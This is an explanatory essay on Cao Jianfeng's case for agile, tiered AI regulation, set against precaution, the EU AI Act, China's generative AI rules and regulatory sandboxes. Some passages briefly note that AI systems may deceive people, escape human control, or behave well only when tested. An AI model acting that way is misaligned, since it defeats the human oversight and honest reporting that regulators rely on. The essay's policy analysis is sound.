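# Cao Jianfeng on agile governance as a model for AI regulation

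## Who is Cao Jianfeng, and what does "agile governance" mean?

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), also known as Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar who works on AI regulation. He argues for agile governance (敏捷治理), meaning regulation designed to be revised often, with companies, experts and the public taking part, as people learn more about a technology and its effects. For AI, this means starting with light rules and changing them as evidence comes in. Cao adopted the idea from others. The World Economic Forum popularized the term in 2018, and an official Chinese expert committee took it up in 2019.

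Cao holds a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. He was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute, the internet company's policy research arm, from 2015 to 2026, and is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Jianfeng Cao* gives these details and lists his main subjects as AI safety and governance, the ethics and philosophy of technology, intellectual property, and cyber law. ChinaFile's *Jeff Cao* (2018) describes him as already studying AI governance and rules for self-driving vehicles. He also sits on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, is vice-chair of a similar committee in Shenzhen, and is an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance.

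He wrote most of his work on AI while employed by Tencent, which is itself subject to AI rules. Tencent develops its own large language model, Hunyuan, whose chief scientist appears in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026). The head of the research institute, Jason Si, is a Tencent vice president who oversees the company's policy research, according to CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Tencent had an obvious interest in light rules, though that alone does not settle whether Cao's arguments are sound. The job also gave him industry experience and contact with policymakers, which an earlier World Economic Forum profile, *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, counts among his strengths. The Berggruen Institute credits him with leading more than a dozen industry reports, but an institute's report is weak evidence of one researcher's opinions, so his own position has to come from what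 he has signed or said on the record.

### Too early or too late

Early rules for a new technology rest on guesswork because hardly anyone knows yet what it will do to people. By the time its effects are plain, firms have invested, users have formed habits, and the technology is hard to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Chen, Wang and Chen (2019) applied it to AI in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation*. *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an essay from Fudan University in Shanghai, estimates that the broader implications of many new things take about ten years to become visible.

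China's internet economy offers examples of both errors, several of which Liu Quan (2022), an administrative lawyer, collects in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*. The country's first peer-to-peer lending platform opened in 2007. Regulators let the business grow, and in 2018 a wave of platforms collapsed, with heavy losses for investors. Facial recognition also spread early. By the time the Supreme People's Court issued its first interpretation on the subject in July 2021 and the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law that August, companies and agencies had already collected a great deal of facial data, which people cannot replace as they can a password.

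Liu's example of the opposite error is less clear-cut. In 2017 seven Chinese agencies banned all initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens. Germany judged tokens case by case, and Liu doubts that a blanket ban was the best measure, though he grants that such offerings are easily used for fraud and money laundering. The ban may have deprived China of some useful finance, but that loss is much harder to observe than a failed lending platform. Most arguments about early rules have the same problem, because a product that never reached the market leaves little evidence.

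Late regulation is hard partly because money has already been spent and partly because of public opinion. Liu, drawing on the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and B. J. Ard, notes that once a technology is stable and has many users, the public may resist regulation even when the harm is obvious and widespread.

The Collingridge dilemma is easy to confuse with the "pacing problem", which Hua describes in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* as the lag of drafting and amending laws behind the development of AI. A quicker legislature would shrink that lag but do much less about the Collingridge dilemma, since even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would know very little about a technology in its first year. Agile governance puts so much weight on revision because a rule made that early is a guess, and it stays in force as one if nobody revisits it.

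One response to ignorance is precautionary regulation, which restricts an activity before anyone has proven its harm because the harm could be grave or irreversible. San Francisco did this in 2019 when it barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Liu describes an opposing, permissive view that regulation is justified only when a specific harm is very likely and serious enough. He thinks the two views are hard to reconcile because the disagreement comes from pessimism and optimism about technology.

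### Inclusive and prudent regulation

Before Chinese policymakers used the word "agile", they called the middle ground "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎监管). This principle means giving a new technology room to develop while watching it and stepping in against serious harm. One example is WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment service. By Liu's account, the government chose to "take a look" before regulating it, despite worries about online speech, mobile payment and small traders on the platform. Tencent, which later employed Cao, thus benefited from this approach.

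The phrase developed in policy on the internet economy. In May 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to explore "prudent regulation" of new internet and sharing-economy businesses. Officials could monitor businesses they could not yet judge and let them develop, but were to regulate strictly where the potential risk was large. "Inclusive" was already in the text, but only as part of the explanation. Liu first finds the full phrase in a January 2017 opinion from the General Office of the State Council (2017), *国务院办公厅关于创新管理优化服务培育壮大经济发展新动能加快新旧动能接续转换的意见*. The office wrote that the rules in some parts of the economy no longer suited new trends. That month Xinhua's *China to improve government service for new economy* (2017) reported on a State Council document, apparently the same one, that let local authorities write their own rules to test new business models in low-risk sectors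 such as logistics, education and tourism.

Ten government departments applied the principle to shared bicycles in August 2017, when riders were leaving them all over the pavements and users' money looked unsafe. The principle became law on 1 January 2020, when Article 55 of the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment began requiring government bodies to regulate new technologies, industries and business models in an inclusive and prudent way. Some local authorities turned the idea into a fixed observation period. Jilin province's market regulator, for example, gave new kinds of business one to two years.

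Liu supports the principle but acknowledges that it gives officials wide discretion over whether, when and how to act. Two regulators may therefore treat the same violation quite differently, and a company cannot easily predict how it will be treated. Article 55 also requires the state to leave "enough" room for development, but no one can objectively measure whether it has done so. Liu's remedies include open decision procedures, trials and review by the courts.

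### From the World Economic Forum to Beijing

The World Economic Forum published its white paper *Agile Governance* in January 2018, and Hua treats it as the first use of the concept. The paper defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that making policy is no longer a job for governments alone. Elmi and Davis (2018) announced the accompanying programme in *How governance is changing in the 4IR* ("4IR" is short for "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the current wave of new technologies). They wanted policymakers to anticipate new technologies instead of mostly reacting to them, and wanted business and civil society to share the work. The Forum drew the contrast more sharply in a later guide for regulators, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), which urged governments to replace "regulate-and-forget"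 with "adapt-and-learn".

China took up the term quickly. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu Yang, 2019) reports that the government set up an expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI in February 2019. On 17 June 2019 the committee issued eight principles, the eighth headed "agile governance". *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the committee's members came from universities and research institutions and consulted the public before publishing the principles.

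The committee adopted the term but only part of the idea. Under the eighth heading, in the English of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), it asks those who develop AI to respect the "natural laws" of its development, find and resolve risks, improve management and governance systems, and keep studying the risks of more advanced AI. In the Chinese text, which Sun Yat-sen University (2024) reprints, they are to find and resolve risks 及时 ("promptly"). The translators left out this word, the only one in the passage about speed. The committee did not ask regulators to start with light regulation or to revise their rules at any interval. Cooperation with companies and the public, which is central for the Forum, appears under the seventh principle, on open collaboration. The closing line about future risks would fit a precautionary document equally well. The committee cited no source for the term,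 so the only evidence of a link to the Forum is that the Forum used the same name earlier.

Xue Lan (薛澜), a public policy scholar who heads Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, did the most to develop the Chinese version. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he is one of the expert committee's seven members and now its chair. In August 2019, two months after the principles came out, he and Zhao Jing published an article on regulating emerging industries, whose title translates as "Towards agile governance".

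Xue explained his thinking to the journalist Kaiser Kuo in a June 2026 interview, published as Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* (2026). He called the pairing of the two words "weird" because governance suggests something formal and slow. Officials usually review all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, and take a draft through experts, stakeholders and due process, he said, but AI has changed by the time they finish. The first element of agile governance is a change of mindset, in which regulators accept that they cannot be comprehensive or accurate on everything and move fast anyway. The second is to stop treating companies as the enemy in a game of cat and mouse, and the third is to use light-touch tools. Xue thinks AI needs this approach more than other technologies do, because new frontier models now arrive within months or even weeks and AI reaches into nearly every area of life.

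The speed and partnership with companies that Xue describes both save time, but they leave the regulator dependent on companies for much of what it knows about them. The Forum's formula partly guards against this by also including civil society.

Official documents have since adopted the term. Hua finds it in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, and in a September 2024 safety framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee. The term is also used in Japan, where the economy ministry has issued white papers on agile governance, according to a speaker's biography in HKU Law's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023). Cao spoke at the same conference on a panel about ethics compliance.

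### The tools

Agile governance draws on several kinds of rule, which differ mainly in how binding they are. Soft law covers norms without direct legal force, such as ethical principles, guidelines and industry codes. The eight principles of 2019 are an example, since there is no fine for ignoring them. Hard law consists of binding rules that the state enforces with penalties. For instance, the city of Jinan fined a driver named Chen Chao 20,000 yuan for carrying passengers through a ride-hailing app without a licence, under Chinese passenger transport rules written for an older kind of business. The appeal court agreed that Chen had broken the rules but cancelled the penalty, partly because the new service met a social need.

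Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, argue that hard law is rigid and slow to respond to risks that spread fast and are difficult to predict. In their view, soft law is flexible and leaves room for experiment, but it has little authority, binds weakly, and includes no supervision of compliance. They conclude that soft law can come first but needs hard law to support it.

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build or test a system, usually voluntary unless a law makes it binding. In 2023, the Chinese standards committee TC260 drafted one on how companies should carry out the country's interim measures on generative AI. Standards matter for agile governance because they let legislators write a general duty once and leave engineers to update the details.

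In a regulatory sandbox, a company runs a limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, and the regulator relaxes or clarifies some rules during the trial. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2015 for financial products. China's central bank began similar trials in 2019, and five Chinese agencies extended the method to car safety in 2022. The company can test more cheaply, and the regulator can gather evidence before writing a general rule. Liu warns that such close contact makes it easier for companies to capture their regulator, and wants independent third parties to evaluate the results.

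Tiered regulation (分类分级) means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and setting stricter duties for the riskier ones. A regulator might require almost nothing of a program that recommends songs, but require testing and human review for one that helps doctors diagnose cancer. The Collingridge dilemma also applies here, on a smaller scale, because regulators often have to assign a system to a tier before its effects are clear. If they can move systems between tiers as evidence arrives, they can at least correct a wrong first guess easily.

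## Why does Cao prefer adaptive rules to precaution?

Cao prefers adaptive rules for most uses of AI because the risk varies greatly between uses and algorithms change faster than outside regulators can follow. He still favors precaution in lending, hiring and medicine, where he wants strict duties in place before anyone comes to harm, and he would leave the final say over a person's life or liberty to a human. This puts him closer to the EU's AI Act than the contrast between "agile" and "precautionary" regulation suggests.

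Cao sets out this position in *当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？* ("When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be ensured?", 2026), a short essay for general readers in *Qunzhong* (群众), a journal of the Communist Party's Jiangsu provincial committee. He does not mention the EU or discuss the precautionary principle, so readers have to infer his view of precaution from what he would and would not restrict in advance.

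### The argument

Cao does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Algorithms already help decide what people read, whether they get a loan and whether an employer sees their CV. They also assist doctors, courts and city governments, so one fault can affect thousands of people.
2. These systems can make mistakes, discriminate, deceive people or even escape human control, and people can misuse them.
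3. The size of the risk differs enormously between uses.
4. Algorithms are hard to see into and change by the day, so regulators outside the company struggle to keep up.

Cao concludes that governance should be "precise and agile" (精准敏捷). Regulators should be strict with high-risk uses and "inclusive and prudent" with low-risk ones, and companies should do much of the daily work of preventing harm.

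The third premise is a good reason for tiered regulation but a weak one for agile regulation, since a government could sort AI systems into tiers once and never revise them. The case for revising rules has to rest on the speed of change, and Cao uses that premise mainly to argue that companies must supervise themselves. He proposes no review dates and no procedure for moving a system from one tier to another. He does propose transparency and accident reports, and without the evidence they supply, regulators would have little basis for revising any rules.

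### What he wants in place beforehand

Transparency is one of the five safeguards Cao calls "seat belts". Companies would disclose AI-generated content, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and explain the outcome of a decision where necessary. They would not have to publish source code or trade secrets. In credit, hiring and medicine, Cao wants fuller explanations for decisions that affect people more. A rejected borrower, for example, needs an explanation in order to contest the decision. Cao also expects transparency to give researchers and regulators first-hand data on AI risks.

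Another safeguard is value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human aims and ethical principles. Cao warns that training an algorithm only to maximize clicks may lead to vulgar content and amplified prejudice. He would set alignment requirements for data cleaning, training and safety testing, and he objects to waiting for trouble and then "patching" the system.

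He also wants companies to report serious accidents and share what they learn, as they do in workplace safety and drug monitoring. A provider would have to report promptly when an algorithm caused major damage or showed serious signs of getting out of control. Companies would also look for problems earlier through an ethics committee, a named safety officer and internal audits.

Human control is the firmest of the five, because Cao allows no exception for better technology where life, liberty or major rights are at stake. A doctor may consult an AI diagnosis but must sign the prescription, and a judge may look at similar cases that software suggests but must decide the case. Cao argues that human review makes it possible to correct mistakes, leaves someone to hold responsible, and protects human dignity.

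The last safeguard is liability. Cao regards AI as a product and rejects legal personhood for it. He would update product liability law so that victims had to prove only that a system was defective and that the defect caused their harm, not where the engineers went wrong. Because companies might have to pay compensation after an accident, they would have a reason to spend more on testing beforehand.

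### How far is this from the EU AI Act?

The EU also sorts AI by risk. A compliance report from East China University of Political Science and Law, *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026), describes four risk tiers and separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The table compares these tiers and rules with Cao's essay.

| Kind of AI | EU AI Act | Cao's essay |
|---|---|---|
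| Prohibited practices | A ban | No banned product, but humans must keep the final decision where life, liberty or major rights are at stake |
| High-risk systems | Requirements for the system and duties for those who supply or use it | Strict supervision, high standards and graded duties to explain |
| Uses with a transparency risk | Disclosure duties | Disclosure of AI-generated content and of interactions with AI |
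| Minimal-risk uses | Few or no specific duties | "Inclusive and prudent" regulation |
| General-purpose models | Separate rules | No separate tier, but alignment requirements during training |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and recruitment, two of the three fields that Cao singles out for stricter explanation duties. The Act is also partly permissive, since its first article, in Ding Xiaodong's Chinese translation, provides for measures to support innovation, especially by small companies and start-ups.

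Any tiered scheme therefore applies precaution to its upper tiers and observation to its lower ones. The disagreement is about which tier a new AI system should start in when nobody knows its effects. A precautionary regulator would start it in a high tier and move it down once it had proved safe, whereas an agile one would start it low and move it up if trouble appeared. Cao does not say which he would do, and his rule covers only systems that regulators already know to be risky or harmless.

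The EU's experience supports Cao's premise about speed. As the Stanford researchers Reuel and Undheim (2024) note in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. General-purpose models then spread, and because they did not fit a scheme based on particular uses, legislators had to add rules for them halfway through the negotiations. Reuel and Undheim argue that if these models had taken off after the Act became law, it might have been largely ineffective against them.

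Reuel and Undheim also criticize the Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which is more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computation, and companies could train models to just under the limit. However, they are wrong that the Act has no provision for updating the threshold, since Article 51 lets the Commission amend it.

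The rest of the Act is open to change too. The European Parliament backed amendments by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to Fudan CGAIG's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The final version came out in June and postponed two groups of high-risk duties. So a precautionary law can also be revised. But legislators postponed those duties before companies had operated under them, so the change could not draw on experience of how they worked, as agile governance is supposed to do.

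Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, call the EU's approach "paternalistic prevention" and contrast it with "partner-style regulation", which they find in both China and Britain. Cao's approach fits neither label well. He relies on companies' internal governance, which resembles partner-style regulation, but his rule about human decisions would bind a company no matter how well it cooperated.

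Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, has a different criticism of the EU's AI Act. In *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配*, Sun (2026) objects that the Act classifies AI by its field of use and its consequences for people's rights, but not by how capable the system is or how good its judgement is. He expects such a law to over-regulate immature AI and under-regulate highly autonomous AI. His criticism also applies to Cao, whose tiers depend on use as well. Such tiers suit a program that only screens CVs, but a single AI agent might both book restaurants and move a company's money.

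### Frontier risk

Cao takes the dangers of the most advanced AI seriously. He lists deception and loss of control among the ways algorithmic decision-making could fail, and he mentions both general AI and superintelligence. He writes that alignment becomes more important for keeping models safe as they grow more capable. He expects the boundary between efficient automation and human control to be a top priority as AI agents gain autonomy. But his *Qunzhong* essay does not propose licensing frontier models, pausing their development or setting a capability level that would trigger extra duties.

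Shenzhen University's law school published an abstract with more detailed proposals in *成果推介:我院曹建峰副教授、郭丹阳助理教授分别在《德国法律杂志》第26卷发表英文论文*, which announces two articles in the *German Law Journal*, one by Cao and one by his colleague Guo Danyang. The abstract is probably Cao's, since it argues for value alignment. It recommends adding alignment assessments to the documents that companies file with regulators, writing technical standards for alignment, and investing in safety research. These measures would apply to the model itself, whatever its use, so they would partly address Sun's criticism.

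Cao was also an expert adviser to a 2026 Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, though he may not agree with its conclusions. These texts are all recent, so they don't show whether he worried as much about frontier risk earlier in his career.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Learning from mistakes works only if the first mistakes are survivable. A bank that has wrongly rejected loan applications can reconsider them, but changing the rules after a disaster does not reverse the deaths it caused.

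Liu Yuanchun (刘元春), the president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, wants much earlier intervention for this kind of reason. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported his remarks at a forum on 24 September 2026 in *刘元春：为什么说AI治理的关口必须前移* (2026). He called AI a "super technology" whose effects on growth and society follow a different path from those of earlier inventions. Several heads of technology companies have warned that uncontrolled AI could be devastating. If they are right, Liu argued, society needs systematic prevention and comprehensive regulation of AI. He did not claim to know that they are right, and a precautionary argument does not require him to know.

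Liu Yuanchun would act early even without a catastrophe, because he expects AI to disrupt employment and widen inequality. He thinks society must stop assuming that things will work out smoothly on their own. Liu was not replying to Cao, who also wants prevention, but they differ over scope. Liu called for comprehensive regulation, while Cao would regulate low-risk uses lightly. The argument from catastrophe is strong for frontier models but much weaker for low-risk uses such as sorting holiday photos.

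Cao responds to the problem of irreversible harm by saying that governance cannot always "mend the fold after the sheep are lost" (亡羊补牢). He warns that small faults can grow into large accidents, so he wants alignment during training and early reporting of danger signs. These measures work for harm that gives some warning. His comparison with medicines is less reassuring, because regulators require trials and approval before a drug is sold and then monitor it, whereas Cao adopts the monitoring without asking for prior approval. Human sign-off is also limited, because a doctor can check one prescription, but nobody can check every step of an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. Cao admits that where to draw this boundary is still an open question.

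Sun, another scholar, thinks that people anxious about AI treat bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence as if they must all arrive together, when the chance of several risks occurring at once is usually far lower than the chance of any one of them. This is a fair warning against regulating everything at once, but it does not help with irreversible harm, which a single disaster can cause.

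Reuel and Undheim have a better answer. They want regulators to set binding minimum safety standards from the start, based on current knowledge, and improve them as they learn more. In this version of adaptive governance, companies would always have to meet the minimum standards, even though their content could change. But regulators would still have to set sufficient standards for dangers they have not yet seen.

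### When should regulators step in?

Cao applies the phrase "inclusive and prudent" to the regulation of low-risk AI, but does not define it or say what would make regulators change their minds about a product. The phrase gives officials so much discretion that they can justify almost any decision, from doing nothing (as "inclusive") to banning a product (as "prudent").

Cao is more definite about high-risk AI. He says that a decision about someone's liberty requires a human, however accurate the software, and that companies must report major damage or serious signs of lost control. But he does not say how much damage is "major", and a company that has to judge this for itself has an incentive to set a high threshold. He also does not say what the regulator must do after receiving a report.

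Others have tried to make the triggers clearer. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, recommend explicit safety bottom lines, which they think also protect industry because clear limits make it harder for officials to treat everything as a security matter. An expert interviewed by China Daily in March 2026 likewise combined agile governance with defined red lines. Du Yanyong, whose essay follows Cao's in *Qunzhong*, points to a list of AI activities requiring an expert ethics review, which ten Chinese ministries issued that month. A company can check such a list before starting work to see whether it needs a review, which it can't learn from the phrase "inclusive and prudent".

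Precise triggers have drawbacks too. They go out of date, and companies can work around them, as the EU's computing threshold shows. The case for frequent revision is strongest here, because regulators can accept a clear but imperfect limit if they have a duty to revisit it. Cao's essay describes tiers and accident reports that could be combined into such a system, but he does not combine them.

### Does his time at Tencent matter?

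In his essay Cao does not address Tencent's interest in light rules, so any reply has to come from what he recommends.

Some of Cao's proposals would suit Tencent, his former employer. Companies would keep their source code private and audit themselves, and he does not ask for outside auditors in the essay. He names news feeds among the algorithms that shape people's lives, but leaves them out of his list of high-risk fields. Their risk tier matters a great deal to a company like Tencent.

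Other recommendations would cost such companies money. Easier compensation claims would expose AI developers to more lawsuits, and compulsory accident reports would reveal their failures to regulators. A lobbyist would be unlikely to propose either. But Cao signed the essay as a university professor, so it is weak evidence of what he would have written while Tencent was paying him.

Replacing one adviser would not remove the wider problem. Reuel and Undheim note that most expertise in generative AI is in companies with their own interests, partly because universities cannot afford the computing power. They list regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator, among the risks of adaptive governance.

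Cao claims that outside supervision cannot keep pace with algorithms and that companies must fill the gap. This claim needs independent checking more than Cao's others. It is partly true, since no ministry can inspect every daily update, but how far regulators fall behind also depends on how many engineers a government hires and what information it can demand. The alignment assessments proposed in the *German Law Journal* abstract would help, because they would give officials something to check besides a company's word.

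## Which instruments does he propose, and how have they worked?

Cao mainly proposes duties for companies, such as labelling AI-generated content and setting up ethics committees. China has tried some of these measures, with mixed results. Labelling went from a vague principle to a detailed legal duty in about six years, but there is little public evidence of what the ethics committees at large technology companies have done. Regulatory sandboxes, which Cao does not recommend in his *Qunzhong* essay, are spreading faster than evidence about their effects.

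### What Cao proposes

Several of Cao's proposals need hard law. Compulsory accident reporting requires legislation because companies rarely publicize their own failures unless they have to. Making it easier for victims to get compensation, as he proposes, also requires legislation. Ethics committees, safety officers and internal audits can start as soft law, since companies can set them up voluntarily.

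The alignment assessments proposed in the *German Law Journal* abstract fall in between, because they would build on filings that companies already make. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to register any algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Adding an alignment test to that filing would be a small legal change, though regulators would still have to decide what counts as a pass. Examiners can count how often a model gives forbidden answers, but they would find it much harder to establish that the model behaves as well when nobody is testing it.

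Alignment also has support from Tencent. Cao and Jason Si, the head of Tencent Research Institute, co-signed an essay in *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI*, a collection from the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. The essay's title presents alignment as a way to build a "healthy and sustainable" ecosystem for large models.

Neither the *Qunzhong* essay nor the abstract puts these measures in order. The sequence people often associate with agile governance, from soft law through standards and sandboxes to hard law, is therefore a general model rather than a programme Cao sets out in those texts.

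### From a principle to a binding duty

According to Zeng and colleagues, soft law can harden in three ways. A legislature can write it into a statute, a court can recognize it in a judgment, or rewards and penalties within an industry can make it binding in practice.

Labelling AI-generated content, which Cao also wants, is a good example of the first route. In 2019 the government's expert committee asked developers to make AI systems more transparent, without saying how. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (text, images, sound or video that AI generates or alters) began requiring providers to label realistic content that might mislead the public. Companies then had to work out the details. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published platform rules for AI-generated content that May, and the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the social network Xiaohongshu also wrote labelling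 rules. Zeng and colleagues expected such company practice to become an important source for national standards.

The standards committee TC260 then issued a voluntary guide to labelling methods in August 2023. In March 2025 the government published a mandatory national standard and new labelling measures, which both took effect that September. Providers must now add visible labels as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata.

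In this case, lawmakers first imposed a general, binding duty to label. That gave companies a reason to experiment with ways to comply, and the state then made one set of methods compulsory as a technical standard. The rule is meant to give viewers labels they notice and trust, but this sequence does not show whether it does.

Soft law with no such duty behind it has done worse. Zeng and colleagues cite an Arizona State University count of 634 AI soft-law programmes worldwide, 60% of which had no publicly listed enforcement mechanism. Tencent, Alibaba and the facial recognition company Megvii all set up ethics committees, but Zeng and colleagues found no published review cases or transparency reports from any of them. Cao relies partly on such committees, and without published records outsiders cannot tell whether they have stopped any dangerous products.

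Standards have other weaknesses. Drafting groups often settle a text among industry contacts before inviting public comment, so small companies have little say and dominant firms can write requirements that keep competitors out. Standards can also conflict with the law. China's more than forty national standards on biometric identification do not count heart rhythm as a biometric feature, but the government's 2021 trial rules on car data do.

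An industry code can even break the law. In July 2023 sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, promised not to disrupt the market with "abnormal" prices. The industry association soon deleted the clause because it conflicted with the Anti-Monopoly Law.

Zeng and colleagues want industry bodies to submit their codes to regulators, who would check them against existing law. Legislators would refer to established standards instead of inventing new definitions. Ethics committees would publish their cases and an annual report, and outside auditors would certify companies. Companies that followed the codes might receive lighter penalties. Most of these remedies rely on the state, so they would make soft law more credible by bringing it closer to binding law.

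### Did China put soft law first?

Zeng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China relied mainly on soft law for AI because it had no dedicated AI statute. Liu and Yang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, concluded nearly the opposite, that hard law dominates the system and there are too few soft constraints. They based this on 42 policies from January 2017 to April 2024, which they found on the websites of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the State Council, several ministries and other official bodies. Laws and regulations made up 52.38% of the policies, plans 21.43%, standards 14.29% and statements of principle 11.90%.

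The two studies counted different kinds of documents, which helps explain their different answers. Liu and Yang included general data laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, and took their documents from official websites. Zeng and colleagues also counted industry pledges and company codes, which are a large part of soft law. Counting documents also gives a statute with heavy fines the same weight as a short guideline.

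Laws and regulations made up 57% of the items that Liu and Yang coded on data protection and 60% of those on algorithms, but only a quarter of those on AI governance in general. China quickly passed hard law on personal data and on what algorithms show people, while it left broader questions about AI to plans, standards and principles. "Soft law first" is therefore a fair description of how China has handled those broader questions, but not of Chinese technology regulation as a whole.

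China had a soft period, but it was short. Only five of the 42 documents came out between 2017 and 2020, and 35 followed in the next three years. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms gave users the right to switch recommendations off, and the deep synthesis rules came ten months later. The count cannot show whether regulators used the soft period to learn what worked.

### How the generative AI rules changed

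The best-documented revision is that of China's rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared. Seven government departments issued the final version that July, with changes that benefited companies. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the draft strongly controlling and describes an abrupt turn towards innovation in the final text.

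| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covered development as well as use of products for the public | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public in China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
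| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to stop a repeat | Correct the model and report to the regulator, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Security assessment and filing | Every provider of a public service | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No separate fines; other laws apply |

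The final rules also call for regulation that is tiered and "inclusive and prudent". Some changes corrected demands that no company could have met, since a language model produces statistically likely text and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. Others, such as dropping the fines, only made the rules milder.

The regulator revised the rules quickly and after public consultation, as agile governance recommends. But, as with the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, the change came before any company had worked under the rules, so it was based mostly on objections and forecasts. "Effective measures" is also vague. TC260 later supplied numbers in its February 2024 document on generative AI security, under which providers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and reach an acceptable-answer rate of at least 90% in sample checks. An alignment assessment like the one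 in the *German Law Journal* abstract could extend such tests.

A general AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023, and two groups of scholars published their own versions in 2023 and 2024, but China still had no such law in late 2026. Yao Xu of Fudan University argued in May 2026 for legislating in small, fast steps. Liu and Yang propose legislating first where basic rights are at stake, as in biometrics and public surveillance, and using sandboxes and industry self-regulation for generative AI. Cao divides AI uses in a similar way, but he has no lighter tier for generative AI.

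### How a sandbox works

Under the EU AI Act, a company enters a sandbox by applying to a national authority and agreeing with it on a written plan for the trial. The authority must publish its selection criteria and normally cannot charge small companies. It then supervises development and testing for a limited time, and can stop the trial if a serious risk appears that nobody can reduce.

Data rules are looser inside the sandbox, but only for projects of substantial public interest in fields such as health or transport. A developer may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if anonymous or synthetic data would not work. The developer must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it after the trial.

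When the company leaves, the authority writes an exit report on what happened and what it learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act. If the company followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fine for breaking the Act during the trial. It still has to compensate anyone the trial injures.

Zhang Guangwei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, finds three gaps in this scheme. It gives companies no relief from liability for injuries, its incentives need clearer rules, and its provisions on data are incomplete. The first point is debatable. Companies might avoid trials that could expose them to large claims, but relieving them of liability would leave the cost with injured people who never agreed to take part, such as a pedestrian hit by a test vehicle. Compulsory insurance would protect both the company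 and the injured person. Cao's proposal to make compensation easier also weighs against an exemption.

As adopted in 2024, the Act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. For China, Zhang Guangwei recommends separate goals for each industry, clear responsibilities, stronger data protection and better exit rules. Exit rules matter because a company that stays in a trial for years has an advantage over competitors that must follow the ordinary rules.

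Chinese scholars have since turned to generative AI. In *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, Luo and Hong propose a dedicated sandbox and connect it with agile governance and with inclusive and prudent regulation. They note that Chinese research on sandboxes has mainly dealt with financial technology. The difference matters for design because a bank can try a payment service on a few thousand customers and refund their losses, whereas a general-purpose model can behave well with a few thousand testers and still fail in uses that none of them tried.

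In *From Static to Agile*, Lü, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how AI sandboxes operate in nine countries. They consider sandbox design still exploratory, and find that countries differ on the legal authority for a sandbox, its limits and how it is run. A comparison of procedures cannot show whether products that pass through a sandbox later cause less harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar products that never entered one, and allow for the likelihood that careful companies are keener to apply. Regulators could more easily count the rules they changed because of a trial.

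### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, one of Cao's early research subjects, have passed through almost every stage in China. The permit system is a practical test of agile governance, though not evidence of Cao's own views. In *Agile Governance*, Shen, Zhu and Zhang (2024) of the China Automotive Technology Research Center argue that the approach suits these vehicles because their risks are highly uncertain and the technology changes in ever shorter cycles.

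Three ministries issued national trial rules for road tests of self-driving cars in April 2018. A company had to test its car on a closed site first, buy insurance and keep a safety driver at the wheel, and its permit covered only certain roads. A 2021 revision added demonstration services carrying passengers or goods. The scheme resembled a sandbox, with controlled entry, a limited area and a regulator collecting results.

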